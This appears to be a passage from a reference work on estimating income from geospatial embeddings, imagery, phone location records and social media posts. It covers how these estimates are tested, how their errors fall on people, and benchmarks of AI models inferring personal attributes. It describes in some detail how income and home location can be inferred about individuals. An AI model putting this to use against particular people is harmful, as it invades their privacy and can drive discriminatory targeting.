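Governments often publish figures only for large areas. Super-resolution means fitting a model to large areas and applying it to smaller ones inside them. This is possible because embeddings are available at a finer scale than the figures. For example, a model might learn from the average embedding and income of each postal code, then estimate the income of a single block group from its average embedding.

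The method assumes that the features that distinguish rich large areas from poor ones also distinguish rich places from poor ones within each area, which can be false. Suppose that counties with many blocks of flats are richer because they contain big cities. A model fitted to counties would then predict that the places with blocks of flats are the richest part of each county, even where the suburbs are richer.

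*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a study of super-resolution that uses embeddings of businesses, learned from 2.7 million Yelp reviews of 135,000 businesses. A graph neural network was trained to predict which businesses each person reviews, which tends to give similar embeddings to businesses with the same customers, even if they are on opposite sides of a city. The embeddings can reveal income because people tend to choose businesses at a similar economic level. Two businesses reviewed by the same person were in neighbourhoods with more similar incomes than when the reviews were shuffled.

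The researchers then labelled each business "high" or "low" according to whether the median income of its ZIP code was above or below the midpoint for all ZIP codes. They trained a second model to predict these labels from the embeddings, and scored each block group by averaging the model's predictions for the businesses inside it.

In Philadelphia, the model ranked a random high-income block group above a random low-income one 80.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Copying each ZIP area's label to all its block groups gave 76.6%. Across five metropolitan areas, the embeddings beat copying by an average of 2.6 percentage points, though they did slightly worse in St Louis. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the published ZIP-level figure. However, the embeddings can sometimes separate two block groups in the same ZIP area, which copying cannot do. The model gives no estimate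 for a block group without any reviewed businesses.

### Adding economic data to AlphaEarth

*AEF-Econ* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaEarth for social and economic tasks in 36 Chinese cities. It combines AlphaEarth's 64 numbers with data on population, night-time lights, vegetation and built-up land, shops and services, and street layout. A neural network compresses these data into 256 numbers for each 100-metre square.

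AEF-Econ's developers also had a language model write a short description of the businesses within 200 metres of each square. They instructed it to leave out brand names but to grade the area's "socioeconomic tier", from high-end to basic. International flagship stores and private banks count as high-end, and wholesale shops and street vendors as basic. Training moves each square's embedding closer to the embedding of its description. The encoders described earlier picked up information about wealth as a by-product of other tasks, but AEF-Econ's developers deliberately put an estimate of it into the training data.

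Hou and colleagues did not test income or education. The closest measure they used is the average asking price of housing, for which R² depended heavily on where they tested:

| Test | R² for housing prices |
|---|---|
| Other squares in the same cities | 0.97 |
| Western cities, after training on the rest of the country | 0.48 |
| Cities of a size and status left out of training | 0.32 |

A developer who reported only the test within cities would give a very misleading idea of how the model does in a new one.

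Averaged over 14 measures in the western cities, R² rose from 0.30 with AlphaEarth alone to 0.85 with AEF-Econ. This overstates the improvement, because some of the 14 measures, including population and night-time lights, are also inputs to AEF-Econ. Most of the gain came from adding data rather than from the new encoder. A ridge regression scored 0.77 when Hou and colleagues gave it AlphaEarth's numbers and the other numerical data directly.

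### Asking a language model to judge a street

A vision-language model can estimate poverty from a photograph without any fitting. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o about 19,500 Street View images from 1,145 block groups in the Phoenix area. They tested whether it could measure the lasting effects of redlining as well as census data can.

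The prompts divide the task into steps. GPT-4o first names the type of housing and lists any visible signs of poor upkeep. It then picks from a list of signs of deprivation in the surroundings, such as debris, potholes, barred windows and very old vehicles. In response to a later prompt, it uses these observations to estimate the share of local households below the poverty line. The prompts forbid inferences about identifiable people. The researchers ran the sequence five times per image and averaged the answers over each block group.

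GPT-4o's estimates explained 60% of the variation in census poverty rates. An older method, which measures how much of each image is road, building, tree and so on, explained 29%. Howell and colleagues suggest that disrepair and neglect are visible in the scene as a whole but not in counts of objects. Both figures come from regressions fitted and scored on the same block groups, so, like r, they do not measure how far the estimates are from the true rates.

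The redlining comparison used 27 block groups that HOLC had graded D. In one version, census data put poverty there 0.64 standard deviations higher than in the comparison areas. GPT-4o's estimates put the gap at 0.58, which is not statistically distinguishable from the census figure, and the older method put it at 0.23. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's estimates can substitute for census data in this kind of study. It is weaker evidence about the effects of redlining, because Phoenix has few graded neighbourhoods and most of the comparison areas never received a HOLC grade.

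### Automating the whole procedure

Google's Planetary Prediction Engine takes a request in ordinary language and some areas with known values, and does the rest. Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Prediction Engine*, describe how language models direct the work:

1. The system works out what kind of prediction the user wants and lists variables that might help.
2. It looks for those variables in public databases and on the open web, and downloads them.
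3. It removes variables that would make the task trivial, such as those used to calculate the target or taken from the same survey.
4. It adds embeddings from PDFM and AlphaEarth.
5. It fits linear models, boosted trees and neural networks with various settings, and keeps the one that does best on held-back data.

Ma and colleagues predicted the Social Vulnerability Index, a set of US government scores based on census data about poverty, schooling, housing and other conditions. They did not test income or education separately. For counties left out of the fitting, the average R² was 0.66, compared with about 0.6 for embeddings alone. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

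They also tried super-resolution, in which models fitted to county data predict values for ZIP code areas. R² was 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a simple model that used only each area's coordinates and state. Nearly all the improvement came from PDFM, which scored 0.37 without any of the variables the system had found. Adding AlphaEarth made the predictions worse, possibly because fine physical detail caused errors in a model fitted to whole counties.

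### Skill and cost

In 2017, estimating income from images took a large engineering project. Gebru and colleagues hired car experts, paid online workers to label photographs, and needed two weeks on 200 processor cores and four graphics processors to find the cars. An ordinary laptop can now fit a ridge regression to downloaded embeddings and free US census figures in seconds.

Prompting a vision-language model takes even less expertise, and it requires known values only to check the answers. But each additional image adds to the cost. The Phoenix study used four prompts per image and five rounds, which required nearly 400,000 responses, and Howell and colleagues studied only one metropolitan area partly to limit the expense.

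The Planetary Prediction Engine mainly saves expert time. Ma and colleagues say that building such models can take specialists weeks. In one example, the system carried out 793 steps in about 55 minutes to forecast where Ebola would spread. The procedure is not specific to disease or disaster relief, so the known values could equally be average incomes or the share of graduates in each neighbourhood.

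Users with less expertise are also less likely to notice when a test overstates a model's accuracy. The system can test its models on randomly chosen areas or on whole regions left out of the training data, and the two methods can give very different scores. Ma and colleagues used a random split for their results on health and environmental risk in US census tracts, so many test areas were next to areas used to train the model.

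## How the estimates are tested, and whom their errors affect

Neighbouring places usually resemble each other, so a model's score depends heavily on how researchers choose the test areas. Suppose a city has ten districts, each with ten block groups of similar income. If researchers randomly pick 20 of the 100 block groups for testing, almost all of them will have others from their own district in the training data. A model could then score well by recognising the district and predicting its typical income, without learning what wealth looks like. Such a model would be useless in another city.

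Embeddings make this shortcut easy because nearby places often have similar embeddings. Many researchers therefore use spatial cross-validation, which leaves whole areas out of training. These can be map tiles a few kilometres wide, counties or entire states. A random split tests whether a model can fill the gaps between places with known incomes, while leaving out states tests whether it works in a part of the country with no income data.

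A random split can be the right test. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) chose one in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* because they consider it closer to how aid agencies use such maps. An agency often has survey results from scattered places across a country and wants estimates for the places in between. The score from a random split becomes misleading when someone applies the model to a region the survey didn't cover.

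### Holding out counties and states

Agarwal and colleagues tested PDFM, Google's model built from searches, maps and visits, in three ways. They held out a random 20% of US counties with all their postal codes, then did the same with 20% of the states. They also tested super-resolution, which here means predicting values for postal codes from county-level values, and scored it separately within each county.

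They compared PDFM with SatCLIP, GeoCLIP and a method that knows nothing about a place except its location. This method, distance-weighted averaging, predicts a place's income from known incomes elsewhere and gives closer places more weight:

prediction = Σᵢ (yᵢ ÷ dᵢᵖ) ÷ Σᵢ (1 ÷ dᵢᵖ)

Here yᵢ is a known income, dᵢ is the distance to it, and p sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With p = 1, a known income of $60,000 ten miles away and one of $90,000 twenty miles away give a prediction of $70,000.

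These were the results for income:

| Method | R², counties held out | R², states held out | Average r inside counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted averaging | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| SatCLIP | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GeoCLIP | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| PDFM | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Averaging the incomes of surrounding counties explains a third of the variation when most of those incomes are known. An embedding that encoded only rough location could do as well. SatCLIP does only slightly better, and it loses most of its score in the second test, where whole states are missing, so much of its score in the first test probably came from location. PDFM loses only 0.09, and copying from neighbours cannot explain most of its score, because many places in the second test have no neighbours with known incomes.

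Home values depend more on region than incomes do. Averaging scores 0.66 for home values with counties held out, nearly twice its score for income, but again falls to −0.09 with states held out. PDFM falls from 0.84 to 0.54. It predicts home values better than incomes when counties are held out but slightly worse when states are held out, which a developer who saw only the county results would miss.

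The last column is the most relevant to redlining within a city. GeoCLIP can distinguish richer parts of the country from poorer ones, even in states for which it has no income data, but after training on county figures it barely distinguishes postal codes within a county. PDFM does much better, although in a county where r is 0.50 its predictions can explain at most a quarter of the variation. PDFM's R² in this kind of test is higher for the country as a whole, at 0.62, because it also reflects how well PDFM separates rich counties from poor ones.

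### Testing CartoVec on map tiles

Gursoy divided the north-eastern United States into tiles of about 5.5 by 4 km and sorted them into five groups. Each group served once as the test set, while the downstream model learned from the others. The scores for CartoVec given at the start of this reference come from this test, which covered 48,087 block groups. Gursoy ran the same test on other inputs:

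| Input to the downstream model | R², share with a degree | R², household income |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| Coordinates converted into 256 random waves | 0.188 | 0.152 |
| SatCLIP | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| Counts of features on OpenStreetMap | 0.318 | 0.292 |
| GeoCLIP | 0.478 | 0.390 |
| CartoVec | 0.492 | 0.429 |

The random waves contain no information about the world and only make it easier for a downstream model to fit a detailed map of the incomes it was trained on. SatCLIP does no better than the random waves, which supports the suspicion that its score comes mainly from location. CartoVec and GeoCLIP clearly add something beyond location. CartoVec beat every alternative on income in all five rounds, but it beat GeoCLIP on education in only three, so the two are about equal on education.

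Gursoy's test is easier than one that holds out whole states, because the test tiles are scattered across the region with no gap around them. A block group at the edge of a test tile may be across the street from a training area. The test therefore measures how well CartoVec estimates missing incomes in a region where most incomes are known. The encoder was also trained on map data for the whole region, including the test tiles, but not on the tiles' incomes. This is realistic because a company would have the same map data.

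The scores also depended heavily on the downstream model. CartoVec's R² for education was 0.178 with simple linear regression and 0.492 with a small neural network.

SatCLIP's R² for income is 0.40 in Agarwal and colleagues' study and 0.15 in Gursoy's. Agarwal and colleagues predicted income for postal codes across the whole country, where large regional differences raise the score, while Gursoy predicted it for smaller areas within one region. Scores from different studies can therefore be used to rank encoders only if the places and the test split are the same.

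### S2Vec and satellite embeddings in unseen regions

S2Vec, which learns from counts of shops, roads and other features, does comparatively well in new places. When Choudhury and colleagues tested it on a part of the United States left out of training, it was usually the best single embedding for predicting median income and population density, against competitors that included SatCLIP and GeoCLIP. Combining it with an embedding of satellite images generally worked better than using either alone. PDFM was not in the comparison, so it is unclear which of Google's two models works better in a new region.

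Purely satellite-based encoders give mixed results. Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, held out ten states and tested six versions of four encoder families, including AlphaEarth, Prithvi and Clay. They used data on 82,646 census tracts. These are average R² values over the six versions:

| Census tract figure | Average R² in held-out states |
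|---|---|
| Homes owned or rented | 0.51 |
| Homes in buildings with ten or more units | 0.48 |
| Residents from a racial or ethnic minority | 0.41 |
| Crowded households | 0.09 |
| Unemployment | 0.06 |
| Gap between high and low incomes | −0.03 |

The encoders do well on types of housing, which are visible from above, but poorly on unemployment. Using only satellite data, a model fitted in other states could predict the minority share of a tract's population much better than its unemployment rate. A lender who used such embeddings to measure economic hardship might therefore measure race more accurately than hardship.

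### Errors in the known values

The sampling error in published incomes limits the score that even a perfect model could get. Hendrix and colleagues note that the American Community Survey has a much larger margin of error than the long census questionnaire it replaced in 2010. If the survey's errors are unrelated to true income, the highest R² a model can expect is:

maximum R² = 1 − (variance of survey errors ÷ variance of published figures)

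Suppose published neighbourhood incomes have a standard deviation of $25,000 and the survey errors have one of $10,000. The maximum score is then 1 − 10,000²/25,000², or 0.84. Even a model that predicted every neighbourhood's true income exactly would score no higher, because it could not predict the survey errors.

Some of the "known" values used for testing are themselves predictions. Agarwal and colleagues and Hendrix and colleagues both tested health predictions against local figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates with a statistical model, so a good score partly means that one model agrees with another.

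In many poorer countries, researchers rely on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview households about their possessions and living conditions. DHS publishes a location for each cluster of households but first shifts it randomly by up to about 2 km in cities and 5 km in the countryside. A satellite image centred on the published point may therefore show a different part of town from the one surveyed.

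The dates of the data often fail to match as well. PDFM's map data are nearly two years newer than its search data. Gursoy used a map made after the 2018–2022 survey period, so CartoVec's training data may include shops that had not yet opened when residents reported their incomes. It is not clear how much this matters. Aiken and colleagues combined images from 2019 with surveys from 2010 to 2019 and found no clear link between the size of the time gap and accuracy. Old images should reduce accuracy most where a neighbourhood has changed quickly, and a national average can hide the errors in a few such places.

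### Shrinkage towards the average

Even with perfect data on the places used for training, these models tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones. This is called shrinkage, and it happens because a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting closer to the average when the evidence is uncertain. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a village that looks as if it should score 80 on a wealth index from 0 to 100. If the training data include one such village and thousands that score around 70, the model will predict something closer to 70.

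Neural networks trained on satellite images of about 69,000 DHS clusters in 30 African countries predicted wealth with an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, which is high for this field. But when true wealth rose by 10 points, the average prediction rose by only 7.9. The slope of the predictions against the true values was therefore 0.79, whereas without shrinkage it would be 1.

The slope is closely related to R². Suppose a model is right on average at every level, so that places it predicts at 50 do average 50. Then:

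slope = variance of predictions ÷ variance of true values = R²

Pettersson and colleagues' results roughly fit this rule. A model with CartoVec's R² of 0.43 for income would have a slope of about 0.43, so its predictions would show less than half of the difference between rich and poor places. The table shows the average prediction for both slopes, assuming the average place has a wealth score of 40.

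| True wealth | Average prediction, slope 0.79 | Average prediction, slope 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 | 27.1 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 60 | 55.8 | 48.6 |
| 80 | 71.6 | 57.2 |

If an aid programme helps every place with a predicted score below 20, the first model will typically exclude a place whose true score is 18, because it predicts 22.6. The second will typically exclude even the place that scores 10. Choosing the poorest fifth of places avoids this problem if all the predictions shrink equally, because their order stays the same. The same error could protect some poor places from a company that avoids areas below a fixed predicted income.

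Shrinkage also makes aid look less effective. If a programme raises true wealth by 10 points and researchers measure the result with the first model, they will find an increase of about 7.9.

The simplest correction reverses the calculation, which for the first model in the table means subtracting 8.4 from each prediction and dividing the result by 0.79. This restores the average gap between rich and poor places, but the division also makes the model's random errors about 27% larger. Another method groups places into fifths by wealth and adds a penalty during training based on the fifth with the largest average error. When Pettersson and colleagues tried it, the slope rose to 0.99 but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. An agency may have to choose between estimates that are more accurate overall and estimates that are fairer to the poorest places.

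### Poor people in cities and the countryside

Satellite-based models are often better at telling cities from villages than rich places from poor ones. Aiken and colleagues found this pattern in ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They summarised satellite images with MOSAIKS, a method that applies thousands of random filters instead of training an encoder, then used ridge regression to predict wealth or income in each country.

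The models ranked places fairly well nationally, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83. In every country, the correlations were lower within urban areas alone and within rural areas alone, and at least one of the two was lower by more than 0.09. Cities are richer on average in all ten countries, so a model can score fairly well nationally largely by recognising buildings. Such a model may be of little use to a programme that operates only in cities.

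Aiken and colleagues also simulated programmes meant to give aid to the poorest 20% of places. Because the number of places was fixed, each one selected by mistake excluded one that should have been selected. In programmes covering a whole country, 54 to 71% of the selected places were truly among the poorest 20%. The range was 46 to 65% for programmes limited to urban areas and 38 to 73% for those limited to rural areas.

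Two errors skew the allocation of aid in opposite directions. Shrinkage makes poor villages look richer than they are, which shifts aid away from the countryside. A model that associates buildings with wealth overestimates the wealth of crowded, poor urban districts, which shifts aid away from the urban poor. In eight of the countries, the first error was stronger, and rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points too little aid. In the United States and the Philippines, where wealth is less closely tied to living in a city, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much.

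The researchers tried two corrections. The first shifted the urban and rural predictions so that each group had the right average. This often helped, but it always increased aid to rural areas, so it could make matters worse in the United States and the Philippines. The second set a separate cut-off for each group so that each received its proper share of aid, and this worked in all ten countries. Both required reliable information about which places were urban, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers predicted that from the satellite images too.

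These were simulations, but according to Aiken and colleagues, such maps have helped governments and aid organisations direct social assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. The work in Togo also used mobile phone data, which can differ between two people in the same village. Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone data, social media and volunteer-made maps could help distinguish richer from poorer places within cities. These sources would also have gaps. Gursoy warns, for example, that uneven volunteer mapping can make an embedding more informative about some communities than others.

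### Uneven gains in population estimates

A similar problem arises in estimating how many people live in each place. Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, compared PDFM embeddings with 23 standard measures, including night-time lights, buildings and roads. They predicted each area's share of the population and tested the models on regions left out of training. These are their median results for random forests, which average many decision trees:

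| Areas predicted | R², PDFM | R², standard measures |
|---|---|---|
| US postal areas | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Brazilian districts | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Nigerian local government areas | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| US counties | 0.66 | 0.75 |

PDFM improved the estimates in all three countries, but in Nigeria neither method explained even a fifth of the variation. The Nigerian figures used for checking may be part of the reason. They are projections from census results that assume every local area in a state has grown at the same rate. A model that correctly detected a fast-growing town could therefore receive a lower score.

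Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely the predicted distribution of people matched the real one. On this test, PDFM helped most in large areas with few roads, buildings and lights, where the standard measures provide little information. That is encouraging for places with poor data, but the gains varied a lot within Nigeria, and in some states PDFM did worse. The researchers also note that searches and other digital activity represent some groups, such as children, poorly.

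For US counties, the standard measures predicted better than PDFM embeddings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that averaging the embeddings from postal areas into counties loses information, whereas buildings and lights can be added up. This is plausible, but the county test also held out whole states, while the postal-area test held out only counties. Some of PDFM's disadvantage could therefore come from predicting places farther from its training data.

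### The case for maps where no recent census exists

The economist Hannah Druckenmiller told Caltech that about half of the world's poorest countries have not held a census in the past ten years. Their governments cannot look up which municipalities are poor. The realistic alternatives to a satellite map may be an outdated census or a single average for a whole province.

The United Nations publishes its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, only for whole countries. In *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery*, Sherman, Proctor, Druckenmiller and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 61,530 municipalities and counties, and for a grid of squares about 10 km across. They fitted a ridge regression to satellite data and index values for provinces, then used it to estimate values for these smaller areas,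 a method called super-resolution.

The estimates explain 96% of the variation between the world's provinces, mostly because they combine the model's predictions with official national averages. Within countries, the satellite model explains 52% of the variation between provinces. It does about as well for income per person (56%) and average years of schooling (51%), but explains only 5% of the variation in life expectancy.

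The municipal estimates are harder to check because most countries have no municipal figures. Sherman and colleagues found census-based figures for three countries. Within provinces, their estimates explained 53% of the variation in Indonesia, 29% in Mexico and 20% in Brazil. The Indonesian figures were from 2019, like the satellite estimates, while the Mexican and Brazilian figures were from 2010, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also tested the method on two quantities with detailed data for many countries. Within provinces, it explained 36% of the variation in a household wealth index and 57% in night-time lights. These tests support the method, but they cannot show how accurate the map is in a particular country without a census.

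Shrinkage is severe in Mexico, where the estimates vary only about half as much as the census-based figures. Even so, Sherman and colleagues found that the map could improve the allocation of aid there. They simulated a programme for the 10% of people with the lowest human development. Targeting whole provinces reached 32.3% of them, while using the satellite map to target municipalities reached 43.7%. More than half of the aid would still go to other people, partly because every municipality contains both richer and poorer residents. The simulation had to assume how much people differ within a municipality.

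The researchers also calculate that 58% of the world's population falls in a different fifth of their country's ranking when municipal estimates replace provincial ones. Some of these changes must be errors, since the estimates explain only part of the differences within provinces. Stanford University's *Satellite imagery and AI unveil hidden development needs* notes that the maps reveal nothing about individual households or neighbourhoods.

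There is some direct evidence that satellite data can replace an old or missing census. Sherman and colleagues cite a comparison of two poverty maps of Malawi. Both used the same kind of survey, but one combined it with a census and the other with satellite and other geographical data. The correlation between the maps was above 0.9. This suggests that a country without a recent census would lose little by using satellite and other geographical data instead, although the agreement does not prove that either map is right.

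Both methods still need the survey. Pettersson and colleagues expect few new DHS data after the funding cuts at USAID, the American aid agency that supported the surveys. Satellites will keep supplying new images, but researchers would have to interpret them using increasingly old records of who was poor, and would have no recent figures for finding errors in the map.

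## From neighbourhood averages to individual people

The tests described so far compare estimates with averages for areas. A lender or an advertiser usually deals with one household, which may be nothing like its neighbours. Ecological inference means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for their area. Its accuracy depends mostly on how similar the households in each area are.

### What an area estimate reveals about a household

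Household incomes vary for two reasons. Some areas are richer than others, and households in the same area earn different amounts. The total variation is the sum of the two:

total variation = variation between area averages + variation within areas

A model that gives every household in an area the same estimate can explain only the variation between areas. Suppose that a fifth of all variation in household income lies between areas, and that a model explains 60% of this fifth. Then:

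R² for households = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

A model with an R² of 0.60 for areas would therefore explain only 12% of the variation between households. If household incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000, guessing the overall average for everyone gives a typical error of $50,000. The model reduces that error by only about 6%, to $46,900. Guessing the exact average income of each household's area would still give a typical error of $44,700.

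The one-fifth share is an illustrative assumption. The true share is larger where rich and poor people live further apart, and larger for small areas such as block groups than for counties. The table shows how the result changes. Its second column uses 0.43, CartoVec's R² for neighbourhood income. This is a rough match because CartoVec predicts the logarithm of median income rather than average income.

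| Share of variation between areas | Explained if area R² is 0.43 | Explained if area R² is 0.60 | Explained if area averages are known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 18% | 30% |

Better satellite images or a better encoder can only move a result closer to the figure in the last column. To exceed that figure, a company needs data that differ between neighbours. AlphaEarth's 10-metre squares can produce different estimates for two adjacent houses. But a downstream model fitted to area averages was not trained to distinguish rich from poor households on the same street, and there are no published figures to check its estimates against.

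A pattern that holds between areas may also reverse among individuals. Rich districts probably attract many food deliveries, so a busy courier's phone may spend the whole day in them. A model that associates these districts with wealth would overestimate the courier's income.

### Why a weak prediction can still be profitable

Suppose a retailer wants to reach the richest fifth of households and sends its catalogue to the fifth with the highest predicted incomes. A prediction that explains 12% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.35 with true income. If predictions and incomes (on a logarithmic scale) both follow bell curves, about 35% of the recipients will belong to the richest fifth, compared with 20% if the retailer chose households at random.

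Each catalogue costs $1. It brings in $4 on average from a household in the richest fifth and nothing from anyone else. These are the results for 100,000 catalogues:

| | Random households | Highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in the richest fifth | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Other recipients | 80,000 | 65,000 |
| Revenue | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$20,000 | +$40,000 |

The prediction turns a loss into a profit even though it is wrong about 65% of the people it selects, because each mistake costs the retailer only a dollar.

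Now suppose a company withholds a good offer from the fifth of households with the lowest predictions. By the same calculation, about 65% of these households are not in the poorest fifth, and about 31% have above-median incomes. Here much of the harm from the mistakes falls on customers. The company may never notice the mistakes, because it doesn't see how the people it excluded would have behaved.

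### Inferring income from a phone's movements

Some data describe a single household. For example, researchers have tested whether photographs of people's houses help to predict their accident risk. Phone location records can reveal much more, because even next-door neighbours usually spend their days in different places. To estimate income from these records, researchers work out where the phone's owner lives, list the places they visit and predict their economic status.

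Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, had unusually good data for checking these steps. They obtained a week of phone locations from Shenzhen, China, in March 2024, linked by device identifier to records of each owner's age band, gender, occupation, income, home and workplace. They drew 5,000 people at random from about 666,000 whose data were complete enough.

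For 71.4% of these people, the community their phone visited most often was their recorded home community. The data set divides Shenzhen into 648 communities, and the match rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers shuffled the identifiers. They used the comparison to check that the phone data and the records belonged to the same people, but it also shows how easily someone can use phone data to find where a person lives. A broker could probably do better by using only the phone's overnight locations.

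Software identifies visits by grouping nearby location readings into stops. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) counts a stop when a phone stays within a 65-metre radius for at least five minutes. Wang and colleagues merged readings within 150 metres of each other's starting point, then matched each stop to the nearest listed place, such as a shop or office, within 50 metres. They matched 91% of stops this way, though the nearest listed place is not always the one the person visited. The resulting diaries had about nine or ten stops per person per day.

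The simplest way to predict a person's status is to use the figures for their area. *Behavioral calibration* randomly assigns American phone users to income groups, using probabilities from census data for each user's home block group. If 30% of the households there belong to the top income group, a user has a 30% chance of being placed in it. Repeating the assignment many times preserves the uncertainty, which suits a study of whole populations because many individual errors cancel out. A company that gives each user one permanent label discards that uncertainty.

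The Shenzhen study also tested how much the movements themselves reveal. Wang and colleagues report that a model ranked a random person with above-median income higher than a random person with below-median income 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent scores for the other attributes were only 54.5 to 55.9%, so income was the easiest to infer.

Under the bell-curve assumptions used for the retailer, a score of 70.8% corresponds to explaining about a fifth of the variation in income between people. In the earlier example, knowing every area's average income would explain as much. Movement records also reveal people's home neighbourhoods, so part of the score may come from where people live rather than where they go.

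The score is hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. Wang and colleagues left out food couriers and taxi drivers, whose routes depend on their customers, but a company's customer list would include them. The score also depends on the quality of the income records. If those incomes were estimates based on addresses or movements, the model would partly be reproducing another model's predictions.

Surveys provide more trustworthy incomes. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a travel survey of the Seattle region with 5,000 to 6,000 participants in each round. They represented a person's day as a network of activities, such as home, school and gym, joined by trips. They measured how varied the trips were, whether the trips formed loops, which kinds of transport people used and whether people travelled alone. Adding these measures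 improved predictions of age, gender, income and household structure, but Uğurel and colleagues call the relationships "often weak, noisy, and highly context dependent" and warn that a model trained in one place may fail in another.

Their survey also shows why a simple accuracy percentage can mislead. In 2023, 59% of respondents were in households earning at least $100,000, the highest of five income bands, so a program that put everyone in that band would be right 59% of the time without using any travel data. The survey diaries also record why and how people travelled, which software has to infer from raw phone locations.

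These models are all trained on data from people whose attributes are already known. *HiCoTraj* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to infer a person's likely demographics step by step from their movements, without such training data. This reduces the skill and data needed to infer an individual's attributes, much as vision-language models have done for estimating poverty from street photographs.

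### Inferring income from posts and photographs

Personal photographs can show clothes, furniture, holidays and cars, so a vision-language model might estimate someone's income from them without knowing the neighbourhood. To test this, researchers need data on people whose real attributes they know. Collecting such data creates the privacy risk they want to study, so many use fictional people instead.

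In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to create over 500 fictional social media users, each with twelve known attributes. Other models then wrote posts and generated pictures to fit these users. The researchers asked versions of Qwen, GPT-4o, Gemini, Doubao, Grok and GLM to infer the attributes, and two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100. Twenty computer science students tried the same task on some of the profiles.

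| Attribute | Best model, text only | Best model, text and images | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Occupation | 71 | 78 | 55 |
| Age | 13 | 66 | 22 |
| Education | 11 | 38 | 35 |
| Income | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Images helped greatly with sex and age, but every model scored below 6 on income. Li and colleagues attribute this to people disclosing their incomes less often than their jobs or hobbies. That is probably true, but the benchmark is weak evidence that real incomes are hard to infer. Its generator used wage statistics to choose an income that fit each person's occupation, and the models were good at identifying occupations, so they should have been able to guess incomes roughly. The scores may be low because the judges wanted a close match or because the models often declined to guess. Posts generated from fictional events and hobbies may also contain fewer signs of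 wealth than photographs of someone's real home.

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used 508 videos that 58 real people in China had already posted online. Models and 60 volunteers chose each video maker's monthly income from six bands and other attributes from similar lists, and could also answer "unknown". The table compares the volunteers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received 15 frames from each video. Gemini's accuracy covers only the cases in which it gave an answer.

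| Attribute | Number of options | Volunteers correct | Gemini correct when it answered | Gemini declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 67% | 78% | 43% |
| Age | 6 | 56% | 73% | 34% |
| Education | 5 | 38% | 51% | 65% |
| Occupation | 22 | 30% | 68% | 57% |
| Income | 6 | 23% | 58% | 71% |

Gemini's 58% for income was the highest of any model, but it excludes the videos for which Gemini declined to guess. The volunteers always guessed, so their 23% is not directly comparable. If refusals count as failures, Gemini identified the right band for about 17% of the videos, which is what random guessing among six bands would achieve. The published percentages fit 18 correct answers out of 31, which would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus declined only 5% of the time and got 26% right.

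A model that makes no prediction for most people could still be useful to a company. The retailer in the earlier example could advertise only to people whose income the model predicts with high confidence, if that confidence is justified.

Zhang and colleagues hid one type of object at a time and ran the models again to see which objects affected the answers. Income estimates depended mainly on the surroundings, while occupation estimates depended on the person. But the objects named in the models' explanations were often not the ones that affected the answers most. For example, the explanations included mobile phones, even though the phones made the estimates worse. Someone who challenged an income estimate by disputing the stated reasons might therefore be arguing about the wrong object.

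More recent benchmarks cover newer models but do not measure how accurately they estimate income. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested over 50 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on images and documents about 40 fictional people. It tested whether a model could work out that a face in one image and an address in another belonged to the same person. The paper reports that 60% of widely used models could make such connections, with accuracy of up to 80%. This ability matters for income because a year of photographs from the same person may reveal a home, a job and several holidays, even if any single photograph reveals little.

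Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to label whether each of 22 attributes could be inferred from 6,736 images. These labels do not show whether an inference would be correct. Of these four benchmarks, only the video study compares income guesses with real people's incomes. The newest models it tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since released much more capable models, so its scores may understate what is now possible.

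### Wealth labels in the location-data market

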